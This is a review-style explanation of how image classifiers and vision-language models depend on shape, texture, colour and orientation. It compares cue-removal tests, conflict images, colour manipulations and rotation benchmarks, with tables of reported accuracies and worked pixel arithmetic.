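One study used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, to weaken shape. At comparable SDI values, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. By this test, the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

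However, Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as the scale. Bending a cat leaves its ears attached and its contours unbroken, so it disrupts local shape much less than shuffling does. Before any matching, at one fixed setting, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to blur than to bending. The reversal may therefore be due more to the gentler distortion than to the matching. The SDI could also overstate the damage from bending, because its measurements depend on a pattern's position in the picture and a network may tolerate small shifts. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models, photographs and measurements they used.

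In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture much more thoroughly, using edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. After 16,384 small steps, a photograph looks like flat patches of colour with clear outlines. To remove shape, they divided the picture into irregular cells by assigning every pixel to the nearest of 32 random points, then filled each cell with a random cut-out from the same photograph.

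The table compares the standard ResNet-50 from Burgert and colleagues with the ResNets from the other two studies, with all results converted to relative accuracy. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are for their fixed setting, before matching.

| Study and network | Texture operation | Accuracy kept | Shape operation | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Bilateral filter | 0.80 | 6 × 6 shuffle | 0.28 |
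| Jiang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Gaussian blur | 0.64 | Grid distortion | 0.72 |
| Heinert and colleagues, ResNet-101 | Edge-enhancing diffusion | 0.33 | Irregular-cell shuffle | 0.86 |

The two shuffling results are surprisingly far apart, given that the pieces are nearly the same size. A square in the 6 × 6 grid covers 1/36 of the picture, and an irregular cell covers 1/32 on average. Differences in the networks, photographs and scoring rules could explain part of the gap, but the shape of the pieces also matters. Across the models of Heinert and colleagues, average accuracy was 0.85 with irregular cells, 0.69 with an 8 × 8 grid of squares and 0.34 with diamonds about the size of those squares.

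Heinert and colleagues combined the two accuracies into a shape-bias score, which ranked models much as the conflict images do (a rank correlation of 0.905). This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because it comes from the best of several ways of extracting texture that they compared. The correlation was only 0.27 with square patches and −0.30 with diamonds.

The preference for texture on conflict images is still well established for ImageNet-trained CNNs. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard image encoders mostly followed texture on such images, made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Adding language to the training shifted them towards shape. It is still unclear whether CNNs also rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer changes with the operations used to remove or isolate a cue.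 Burgert and colleagues have shown that a preference on conflict images can't settle that question, and it remains open after their own measurements.

### Local shape, texture and the whole object

Part of the dispute is over the definition of texture. Burgert and colleagues define it as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and allow it to contain small shapes, as in their pictures of many bottles. A row of bus windows could therefore be local shape under the first definition and texture under the second. The fine shuffle cuts a 224-pixel picture into squares about 37 pixels wide, small enough to break up many such patterns. A network that fails on the shuffled picture may have lost a cue that Geirhos and colleagues would have called texture.

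The original claim was that CNNs classify by local textures instead of global shapes, and the coarse shuffle fits the part about global shapes quite well. The standard ResNet-50 kept 0.83 of its accuracy with the large parts of the object in the wrong places. However, people kept 0.97 of theirs, so this is an easy test. Each shuffled square is 75 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a whole face.

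Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a stricter test of holistic shape processing. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model can distinguish them only by the arrangement. A model scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance once in 81 attempts with nine classes.

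A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures got 23.6% of the pairs right. SigLIP, which is trained on captioned images in much the same way as CLIP, got 77.8% with an image encoder of the same type and size. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the overall arrangement. Some of the gap in pair scores may arise because the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and a model trained on web images has probably seen more paintings than one trained on ImageNet.

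Doshi and colleagues also found that training on stylised images, which greatly raises shape bias on conflict images, had little or no effect on this score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) similarly reports that a network trained on stylised images lost accuracy much as an ordinary one did when its test pictures were shuffled or had their patches rotated. A network can evidently learn to ignore misleading textures without learning to use the shape of the whole object.

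### Object photographs, medical images and aerial views

Weakening a cue is more practical than style transfer because it works on any kind of picture. A researcher can blur a tissue sample, for example, but a conflict image needs recognisable objects with characteristic surfaces. Burgert and colleagues weakened cues to compare ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields, namely everyday photography, medical imaging and remote sensing (aerial and satellite pictures). They report the results as relative accuracy, rescaled for chance.

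Shuffling lowered accuracy most on everyday photographs. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most medical datasets; the exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Texture filtering lowered accuracy most in remote sensing, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, are surface patterns rather than objects with an outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy notably in remote sensing, probably because colour is a good indicator of land cover.

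The operations differ in strength, but this matters less here because each comparison applies the same operation to all three fields. However, picture sizes ranged from 224 to 600 pixels, so a filter of fixed width removed different details from large pictures than from small ones. Results also varied within fields. In medicine, the texture filter clearly reduced accuracy on tissue and blood-cell images but had little effect on retina and skin images.

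The initial weights had a smaller influence. The medical and remote-sensing networks in the main comparison were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues started the remote-sensing networks from ImageNet weights instead, the performance loss from weakening texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and the loss from shuffling grew by up to 7%. The overall pattern remained, which suggests that it comes mainly from the images and classes.

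### REFINED-BIAS: showing each cue alone

Removing a cue always leaves some doubt about how much of it survived. Kim and colleagues' test, REFINED-BIAS, instead shows a network one cue at a time. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 source images, for a total of 6,000.

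To make a shape image, software finds the object and blurs its interior to suppress texture. It then draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. Kim and colleagues removed unsuitable images by hand, but the main tests led to the same conclusions without this step.

Human raters found these images much clearer than the conflict images. Of the 88 raters, 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the conflict images. Agreement on the new images, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the conflict images. On average, raters correctly identified 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures.

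A network ranks every label it knows, not just the 20 classes in the test. If the correct label for image *i* has rank *r*ᵢ, then the sensitivity to a cue, over *N* images, is

sensitivity = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ (1 / *r*ᵢ).

Suppose a network ranks "hourglass" first, second and tenth for three hourglass drawings. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53. If it ranks "strawberry" first, first and fourth for three strawberry textures, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.75. Unlike plain accuracy, these scores give some credit for a near miss. Kim and colleagues define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Here, texture preference is 0.75 / (0.53 + 0.75) = 0.58.

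BagNet-9, a CNN that can only combine evidence from windows of 9 by 9 pixels, provides a good check on the test because it should be almost insensitive to shape. Its shape sensitivity is 0.05, and its texture sensitivity is 0.72.

For a standard ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The sensitivities they list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 instead. Across 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, higher ImageNet accuracy was associated with higher sensitivity to both cues. One modern training recipe raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83, and texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.67.

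This link is a correlation, and it doesn't hold for both cues when the architecture changes. From VGG-11 to ResNet-152, both CNNs, accuracy rises from 70.4% to 78.3% and shape sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.64, but texture sensitivity falls from 0.74 to 0.52. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because each response in the deeper network can draw on a larger area of the picture. Better training can evidently improve the use of both cues, while some changes in architecture seem to increase the use of one and reduce the use of the other.

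### Can separate cues reveal a preference?

Kim and colleagues argue that a fair measure of preference should start from what a network can use when each cue is clear, so that an unrecognisable cue doesn't count as a rejected one. This is a reasonable objection to the conflict images, but their ratio still compares how sensitive a network is to each cue. No test that shows the cues separately could distinguish two networks that recognise hourglass drawings and strawberry textures equally well, even if one always followed shape when the cues conflicted and the other always followed texture.

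The ratio also depends on which classes are used. REFINED-BIAS takes its shapes and textures from different classes, so replacing strawberries with a class whose texture is harder to recognise would lower a network's "texture preference" without any change to the network. Kim and colleagues compared their chosen classes with more ambiguous ones. Four kinds of training that they expected to encourage the use of shape all produced a significant shift towards it on the chosen classes, but none did on the ambiguous ones. They see this as a reason to use distinctive classes, which is sensible for a diagnostic test but leaves open how far the scores apply to the many objects without a distinctive outline or surface.

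The two sensitivities are more informative than their ratio. Adversarial training trains a network on pictures with small pixel changes designed to fool it. In one series of ResNet-50s, its strongest form raised shape bias on the conflict images from 0.22 to 0.74. On REFINED-BIAS, however, the network's shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.50, so the higher shape bias did not mean that the network had become better at using shape.

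The figures of 0.49 and 0.77 for the standard ResNet-50 are therefore consistent. The network recognises clear shapes and clear textures about equally well, at least for these 20 classes, but still usually gives the texture's class when style transfer combines them in one picture. This could be a real preference for texture, or it could happen because the texture fills more of the picture. Deciding between these explanations would require conflict images in which both cues are equally easy to recognise.

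## Changing colour

The standard ResNet-50 lost only 8% of its accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' 16-class test when colour was removed from ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell much further in other colour tests. One network's accuracy on flowers fell from 92% to 17% in greyscale, and another's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57% to 1% when the pictures kept only their blue channel. The results differ partly because the tests change the pixels in very different ways. Colour also helps much more with some classes than with others.

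### What each change does to a pixel

Take one pixel from the side of a school bus, with red 240, green 180 and blue 20 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Greyscale conversion replaces the three numbers with a weighted average that approximates how bright the colour looks:

0.299 × 240 + 0.587 × 180 + 0.114 × 20 ≈ 180.

The pixel becomes (180, 180, 180), a light grey. Many other colours give the same grey, so the yellow can't be recovered from it.

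Hue rotation uses a different description of colour, called HSV. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the three channel numbers. When a pixel's largest number is red and its smallest is blue, its hue is 60° × (green − blue) / (red − blue). For the pixel (240, 180, 20), this is 60° × 160 / 220, or about 44°. Adding 120° gives 164°, a bluish green. Saturation and value stay the same, so the new pixel is (20, 240, 180). A 120° rotation moves the red number to green, the green number to blue and the blue number to red.

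The table shows what several changes do to the bus pixel. Brightness comes from the greyscale formula.

| Change | New pixel | Brightness | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (240, 180, 20) | 180 | Everything |
| Greyscale | (180, 180, 180) | 180 | Brightness |
| Hue rotated by 120° | (20, 240, 180) | 167 | Saturation and value |
| Hue rotated by 240° | (180, 20, 240) | 93 | Saturation and value |
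| Inversion (255 minus each number) | (15, 75, 235) | 75 | Position of edges, with light and dark reversed |
| Blue channel removed | (240, 180, 0) | 177 | Red and green |
| Only blue channel kept | (0, 0, 20) | 2 | Blue |
| Green tint, 40% of the mixture | (144, 210, 12) | 168 | Layout, at lower contrast |

Hue rotation keeps "value" but can change brightness a great deal. Suppose the bus stands against a darker blue sky of (100, 150, 230), which has a brightness of 144. After a rotation of 240°, the bus has a brightness of 93 and the sky 191, so the bus is now darker than the sky. Changes in brightness may therefore cause some of the accuracy loss that a network shows under hue rotation.

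Recolouring one object applies the same arithmetic only inside its outline. This comes closest to repainting the bus, although software first has to find the outline. Hue rotation doesn't change black, white or grey, which have no hue, so a white bus stays white whatever the angle of rotation.

### Missing colour and false colour

Converting a photo of a bus to greyscale removes the colour evidence a classifier could use, whereas recolouring the bus purple replaces it with evidence for another class. Tanaka and Presnell found in 1999 that this difference also affects people, who named objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and most slowly in the wrong colours.

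Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, ran a similar comparison on CNNs. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of six datasets in normal colours. They then tested it on normal pictures, greyscale ones and ones with switched channels, which is the same as a hue rotation of 240°. These are the accuracies for five of the datasets:

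| Dataset | Normal colours | Greyscale | Channels switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers, 102 kinds | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 mixed classes | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Oxford Pets, 37 cat and dog breeds | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| STL-10, 10 broad classes | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |

False colour reduced accuracy more than missing colour did on every dataset. Accuracy fell most for flowers and birds, probably because two species can have much the same shape and differ mainly in colour. But these datasets also have many classes, which Singh and colleagues point out could explain part of the pattern, and the bird set has only about 30 training pictures per species. Three other CNNs gave similar results, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture. An earlier study by Buhrmester and colleagues (2019) found that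 recognition of deer, foxes, rabbits, beavers and landscapes depended heavily on colour.

Starting from ImageNet weights helped considerably. It raised greyscale accuracy from 17% to 65% on flowers and from 12% to 31% on birds.

Greyscale and false colour test different kinds of dependence on colour. Singh and colleagues trained a network to recognise birds in pictures with randomly switched channels and other colour changes, then trained it again on normal pictures. It scored 71.5% in normal colours and 69.9% with switched channels, but only 45.4% in greyscale. The network could cope with the wrong colours, but it presumably still used differences between colours, such as the contrast between a wing patch and the body.

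### Removed channels and tints

*Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen, 2021) tested existing networks on 49,101 colour photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The table compares AlexNet, from 2012, with a ResNet and EfficientNet-B7, a large CNN from 2019.

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Saturation set to zero | 32.6% | 67.4% | 79.7% |
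| Hue set to zero (red) | 35.6% | 67.6% | 79.9% |
| Blue channel removed | 23.3% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Red channel removed | 12.8% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Green channel removed | 4.2% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Only blue channel kept | 0.9% | 18.6% | 61.6% |

Setting saturation to zero in HSV produces a different grey picture from the one the usual greyscale formula gives. Each pixel keeps the value of its largest colour channel, so the yellow bus turns almost white.

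When De and Pedersen set every hue to red, the networks' wrong answers tended to be classes such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market. When they kept only the blue channel, the wrong answers were jellyfish, other underwater things or night scenes. The networks evidently used the false colour as a clue. But keeping only the blue channel also removed a lot of brightness information, because anything yellow, red or green turns nearly black. The fall to 18.6% therefore overstates how much the ResNet depends on hue.

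Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid 27 transparent colours over each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The colours include black, grey and white, which are useful controls because they reduce contrast without adding a hue. A ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the original pictures, 81.9% under the grey tint, 51.7% under green and 49.3% under magenta, so lower contrast accounts for only a small part of the loss from the coloured tints. AlexNet fell from 71.6% to 11.6% under green, while GoogLeNet scored at least 63.9% under every tint.

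These figures need some caution because a second table in the same paper gives lower scores for the same ResNet-50 on the tinted pictures, such as 77.3% under grey and 45.3% under magenta. AlexNet's score on the originals is also 15 points higher than in De and Pedersen's test, which suggests that some of the pictures came from AlexNet's training data. The large gap between grey and coloured tints is more reliable than any single score because it appears in both tables.

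Hu and Shi's results suggest that deeper ResNets are more robust, although Hu and Shi conclude that they are no more robust, because their accuracy falls in proportion. Under magenta, the 18-layer ResNet kept 48% of its original accuracy and the 152-layer one kept 66%. De and Pedersen likewise found that the larger EfficientNets generally lost less accuracy.

### The colour of the light

Tinting a whole picture is more like changing the colour of the light than repainting the objects in it. Hu and Shi photographed street signs through coloured filters, and a ResNet-50 misclassified the signs as scoreboards and coral reefs.

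Each channel of a pixel is roughly the strength of the light in that channel multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Suppose a bluish lamp multiplies red by 0.7, green by 0.9 and blue by 1.2. The bus pixel changes from (240, 180, 20) to (168, 162, 24), and a grey wall changes from (200, 200, 200) to (140, 180, 240). The wall's blue tint indicates the colour of the lamp, and people use such clues to see the bus as yellow under most lights. Repainting the bus would leave the wall grey. Rotating the hue of the whole picture would also leave it grey, so hue rotation is a poor imitation of a coloured lamp.

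A model can be robust to one kind of change but not the other. Ibrahim and colleagues found only a small accuracy gap when they changed the colour of the light.

Training a model to cope with varied lighting can also make it ignore the colour of objects. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In greyscale, the ordinary model's success rate fell almost to zero. A model trained under varied lighting succeeded about 90% of the time on one set of tasks, with or without colour. It had learned to disregard colour, which worked because the standard tasks rarely include two objects that differ only in colour. A robot using this model would have trouble fetching a red cup that stood beside a blue one of the same shape.

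### Learning from greyscale or edge-trained teachers

The classifier studies from 2020 to 2022 compare networks that differ in many ways at once. *The Shape of Events*, from September 2026, instead compares networks that share one architecture, ResNet-34, but were trained differently. Several learned by distillation, in which a student network learns from both the correct labels and a teacher network's class probabilities. Every student was trained on colour photographs, while its teacher had learned from greyscale pictures, edge drawings or the output of an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not colour.

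The hue test rotated the whole picture in steps of 36°, and the average covers ten angles, including the unrotated picture.

| Network | Normal colours | Greyscale | Average over hue angles | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 0.21 |
| Greyscale teacher | 74.6% | 69.5% | – | 0.25 |
| Edge teacher | 71.2% | 65.1% | 66.1% | 0.27 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 0.38 |
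| Trained on stylised images too | 72.2% | 62.5% | 62.3% | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 0.57 |

The greyscale teacher's student lost 5 points of accuracy in greyscale, compared with 11 for the standard network, and was slightly more accurate in normal colours. *The Shape of Events* describes this student as more stable under hue rotation than the standard network, but no more stable than the event-camera student. The edge teacher's student had the best average in the hue test but was almost 3 points less accurate in normal colours. Each network comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

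Excluding the unrotated picture, the standard network averaged about 60.5% accuracy under hue rotation, 2 points below its greyscale score. On average, false colour therefore did little more harm than missing colour, although accuracy dropped sharply at some angles. The gap between false colour and greyscale was much wider in the 2020 study, which tested only a 240° rotation, which darkens yellow objects considerably.

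Shape bias was a poor predictor of dependence on colour. Training on stylised images doubled shape bias but barely changed the results of either colour test. Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias and by far the largest losses on those tests. *The Shape of Events* suggests that a network that can no longer use fine texture may rely more on colour.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the standard network lost about 16% of its accuracy in greyscale, twice the loss of the ResNet-50 in the 16-class test. This is probably because colour matters less for telling a cat from a car than for telling one kind of bird from another.

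### CLIP and unusually coloured fruit

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how much CLIP depends on colour. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared CLIP's vectors for artworks with its vectors for greyscale copies. The cosine similarity between original and copy averaged about 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The paper takes this as a sign that colour plays a fairly limited role.

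*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. It combined 37 class names with nine colours into search phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each of the 333 phrases and removed irrelevant ones by hand. The accuracy of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder fell from 81.0% on ordinary pictures to 51.3% on these. For a yellow aubergine, its predictions shifted towards lemon and other yellow things.

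Both results can be right, since the first test removes colour from pictures of all kinds, while the second uses unusual colours for objects that people also recognise partly by colour. A small shift in the vector can also change the answer when two class names are close together. But the 30-point drop probably isn't due to colour alone, because the oddly coloured fruit appears in different photographs from the ordinary fruit. A web search for "purple lemon" may well return unusual varieties, drawings or edited pictures.

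### ColorBench: ten versions of one question

*COLORBENCH* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on 493 seed images, each with a multiple-choice question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. Software made nine new versions of each image by shifting the hue of the whole picture, the object in the question, or the largest region unrelated to the question by 90°, 180° or 270°. People then removed images whose changes looked unnatural or were too slight to notice.

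A model's robustness score is the share of seed images for which it answers correctly on the original and all nine recoloured versions.

| Model | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |

Larger models generally did better, but GPT-4o ranked near the bottom when it had to answer with a single letter. Asking it to reason first raised its score by almost 24 points on the same pictures and questions. Liang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more confident of the correct answer.

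The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores lower than the accuracy on single pictures. If a model's mistakes were independent, 93% accuracy on each picture would give a score of 0.93¹⁰, or 48%. Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard questions, so GPT-4o's accuracy per picture was probably below 93%. Questions that the model gets wrong even in the original colours also count as failures. Running the test with ten identical copies of each image would show how much of the loss comes from inconsistency unrelated to colour.

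The score also combines all three kinds of region, so it can't show whether recolouring the object does more harm than recolouring its surroundings. That comparison would be useful because a model that fails when only an irrelevant wall changes colour has a different problem from one that fails to recognise a blue banana.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT-4o's low score is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

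### Naming colours is a separate ability

CLIP labels a yellow aubergine "lemon", which fits the colour but is the wrong object. A VLM can also make the opposite mistake, recognising a blue banana but calling it yellow. Robustness tests detect the first kind of error, and colour-naming tests detect the second.

ColorBench measures both colour recognition and robustness to colour changes, and the two are only loosely related. In its colour-recognition task, models name an object's colour or say which colours a picture contains. Eight of the 32 VLMs scored exactly 72.4% on this task, but their robustness scores ranged from 63.7% to 83.0%. GPT-4o recognised colours slightly better than InternVL2.5-78B (76.3% against 75.0%) but scored 40 points lower on robustness. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, reached 84.2% on colour recognition, compared with 92.0% for people, but Liang and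 colleagues didn't test its robustness.

A model can also misname a colour because of what it attends to. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP by having it assign a single colour label to each picture of an object on a background. CLIP favoured chromatic colours over black, white and grey.

A correct colour name doesn't prove that a model used the colour in the image, because an encoder that recognises a banana can supply "yellow" when the picture is grey. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read an object's typical colour from the internal representations of CLIP and other encoders. Even on grey pictures, the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common colour (14%). With one CLIP encoder, they reached 44% on grey pictures, but only 37% after the encoder was trained further as part of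 a VLM called Molmo.

To tell whether a model reads an object's colour from the image or recalls its usual colour, a test needs objects in the wrong colours. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) tested VLMs on pictures that contradict common sense. Most models scored only around 30% on its object-colour task.

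## Changing orientation and viewpoint

Recolouring a school bus does not change its outline, but in-plane rotation and changes of viewpoint do. In-plane rotation only moves pixels, so turning the photograph back restores the original. A new viewpoint hides some surfaces, such as the windscreen, and reveals others, such as the emergency door at the back.

Training a model to handle in-plane rotation is much easier than training it to handle changes in 3D viewpoint. Software can turn a photograph by any angle and add the copies to a training set, but it can't determine what the back of a particular bus looks like from a photograph of its front. Abbas and Deny (2022) point out in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that adding new 3D views to a large photograph collection would be technically hard.

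Recognising the bus whichever way it is turned is a different task from reporting which way it is turned. A model whose features were fully invariant to orientation could do the first perfectly but not the second, while a model with equivariant features could do both.

### Why convolution copes better with shifts than with rotations

A CNN applies the same filter at every position. Write *x*(*p*) for the brightness of the image at position *p*, and *w*(*k*) for the filter's weight at offset *k* from its centre. The filter's response at *p* is

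*y*(*p*) = Σₖ *w*(*k*) · *x*(*p* + *k*).

If the whole picture moves by *t*, the new response at *p* is the old response at *p* − *t*, so the numbers stay the same and only their positions change. If the picture turns by a rotation *R* about its centre, the new response at *p* is

Σₖ *w*(*Rk*) · *x*(*R*⁻¹*p* + *k*).

When a picture is rotated, each filter's weights line up with different parts of it. The filter then gives the response that a copy of it, turned by the same angle in the opposite direction, would have given on the original picture. The network can match its old responses only if it has also learned a copy of the filter turned in the same direction as the picture.

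A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 200 − 50 = 150 at a vertical boundary with a dark area (50) on the left and a light one (200) on the right. If the boundary moves sideways, the filter gives 150 in the new place. A quarter turn makes the boundary horizontal, so neighbours in the same row are equal and the filter gives 0 everywhere.

Neural networks don't handle shifts perfectly. CNNs usually skip some positions to save computation, so moving a picture by one pixel can change which responses the next layer receives. Vision transformers have a similar problem because they cut the picture along a fixed grid. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Shifman and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed the predictions of encoders such as CLIP in up to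 40% of cases.

### Classifying turned photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019) that rotations and shifts alone can fool a classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes their three ways of finding a harmful combination of the two. The first follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the network's error fastest. The second tries every combination on a grid, and the third tries several at random and keeps the most harmful. According to the survey, accuracy fell by 34% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset, even though the networks had trained on randomly transformed pictures.

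Gradient search is the standard way to find harmful changes to individual pixels, but it didn't reliably find the worst rotation or shift. A grid search is practical because only three numbers vary, one angle and two shifts. Trying 31 angles at 25 positions, for example, means testing 775 versions of a picture.

These are worst-case results, since a single harmful combination counts as a failure. They overstate what happens to a photograph turned by a random angle. Abbas and Deny measured average accuracy instead and found that one family of CNNs, the Noisy Student EfficientNets, stayed very accurate when the whole picture was turned. These networks had trained on 300 million pictures, with rotation among the random alterations. Engstrom and colleagues had found that training with random rotations gives relatively little protection. The two results don't really conflict, because the researchers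 counted failures differently and tested networks trained on different amounts of data.

### RotBench: which way up is the picture?

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs the other task, reporting the rotation. The benchmark has 350 images of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, although 25 of these appear in both of its parts. Niu and colleagues cropped the images to squares so that their proportions would not reveal the rotation, and discarded images that look much the same at every angle, such as a table seen from directly above.

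The model received each image rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counter-clockwise and had to choose among those four angles, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results on the 50 images that people also judged. Most of these have subtler clues than the rest of the benchmark.

| Observer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
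| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The high scores at 0° come partly from models answering "upright" by default. Qwen seems to do this, since it scored 95% on upright images but only 3% on upside-down ones. The larger models could usually tell upright from upside down, but all of them did poorly on sideways images.

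A model that always noticed when an image was sideways but guessed the direction would average 50% accuracy on images rotated by 90° and 270°. The four larger models in the table average between 43% and 50%. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether an image had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise images and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones, so its answer hardly depended on the image. GPT-5 did considerably better on this two-way question than on the four-way test, so some of its mistakes on the four-way test must come from confusing sideways images with upright or upside-down ones.

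Niu and colleagues gave models captions, object locations, depth maps and outlines, and asked them to reason step by step. None of this reliably helped, as gains at one sideways angle often came with losses at the other. Fine-tuning Qwen on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down images to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90° and 270° kept moving in opposite directions.

A voting method worked much better for GPT-4o. It rotates the image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, queries the model about each copy, subtracts the added angle from each answer and takes the majority. Suppose the true angle is 270° and the model answers "90°" for every sideways image but is right about upright and upside-down ones. The four copies are at 270°, 0°, 90° and 180°, and the model answers 90°, 0°, 90° and 180°. Subtracting the added angles gives 90°, 270°, 270° and 270°, so the majority is right although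 the model was wrong about the original image. With voting, GPT-4o scored 80% to 88% at all four angles. The method needs four queries per image and assumes that the only possible rotations are quarter turns.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores may not apply to current ones. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 VLMs on a related ability, judging how an object is turned in three dimensions, with 33,656 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were coarse, such as whether a car faces towards or away from the camera, and others required an angle. The best scores were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the precise ones. The models performed about 30% worse on questions about rotating an object than on questions about its present pose. A bounding box marked the object in each question, so it is less likely that the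 models simply failed to find it.

### Sideways photographs in 3D reconstruction

Sideways photographs are common because many cameras and phones store a portrait shot sideways and add a tag that records how to rotate it. Photo viewers follow the tag, but other software may ignore or lose it. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) tested how sideways photographs affect five models that estimate a scene's 3D shape and each camera's position and direction from a set of photographs.

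If a photograph is rotated by 90°, the estimated camera should also rotate by 90° and everything else should stay the same, so this is a test of equivariance. Shi and Gong rotated each estimated camera back by the known angle before scoring it, so that they didn't penalise a model for tracking the rotation correctly.

Each set had 12 photographs. In 30 scenes, Shi and Gong turned three of the 12 sideways. In four others, they used photographs that are already stored sideways in ETH3D, a standard benchmark. The score is the share of camera pairs the model gets right, averaged over tolerances from 0° to 30°. A pair is correct at a given tolerance if the model's errors in estimating the rotation between the two cameras and the direction from one to the other are both within that tolerance.

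| Model | All 12 upright | Loss with three turned | Loss with ETH3D's sideways photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

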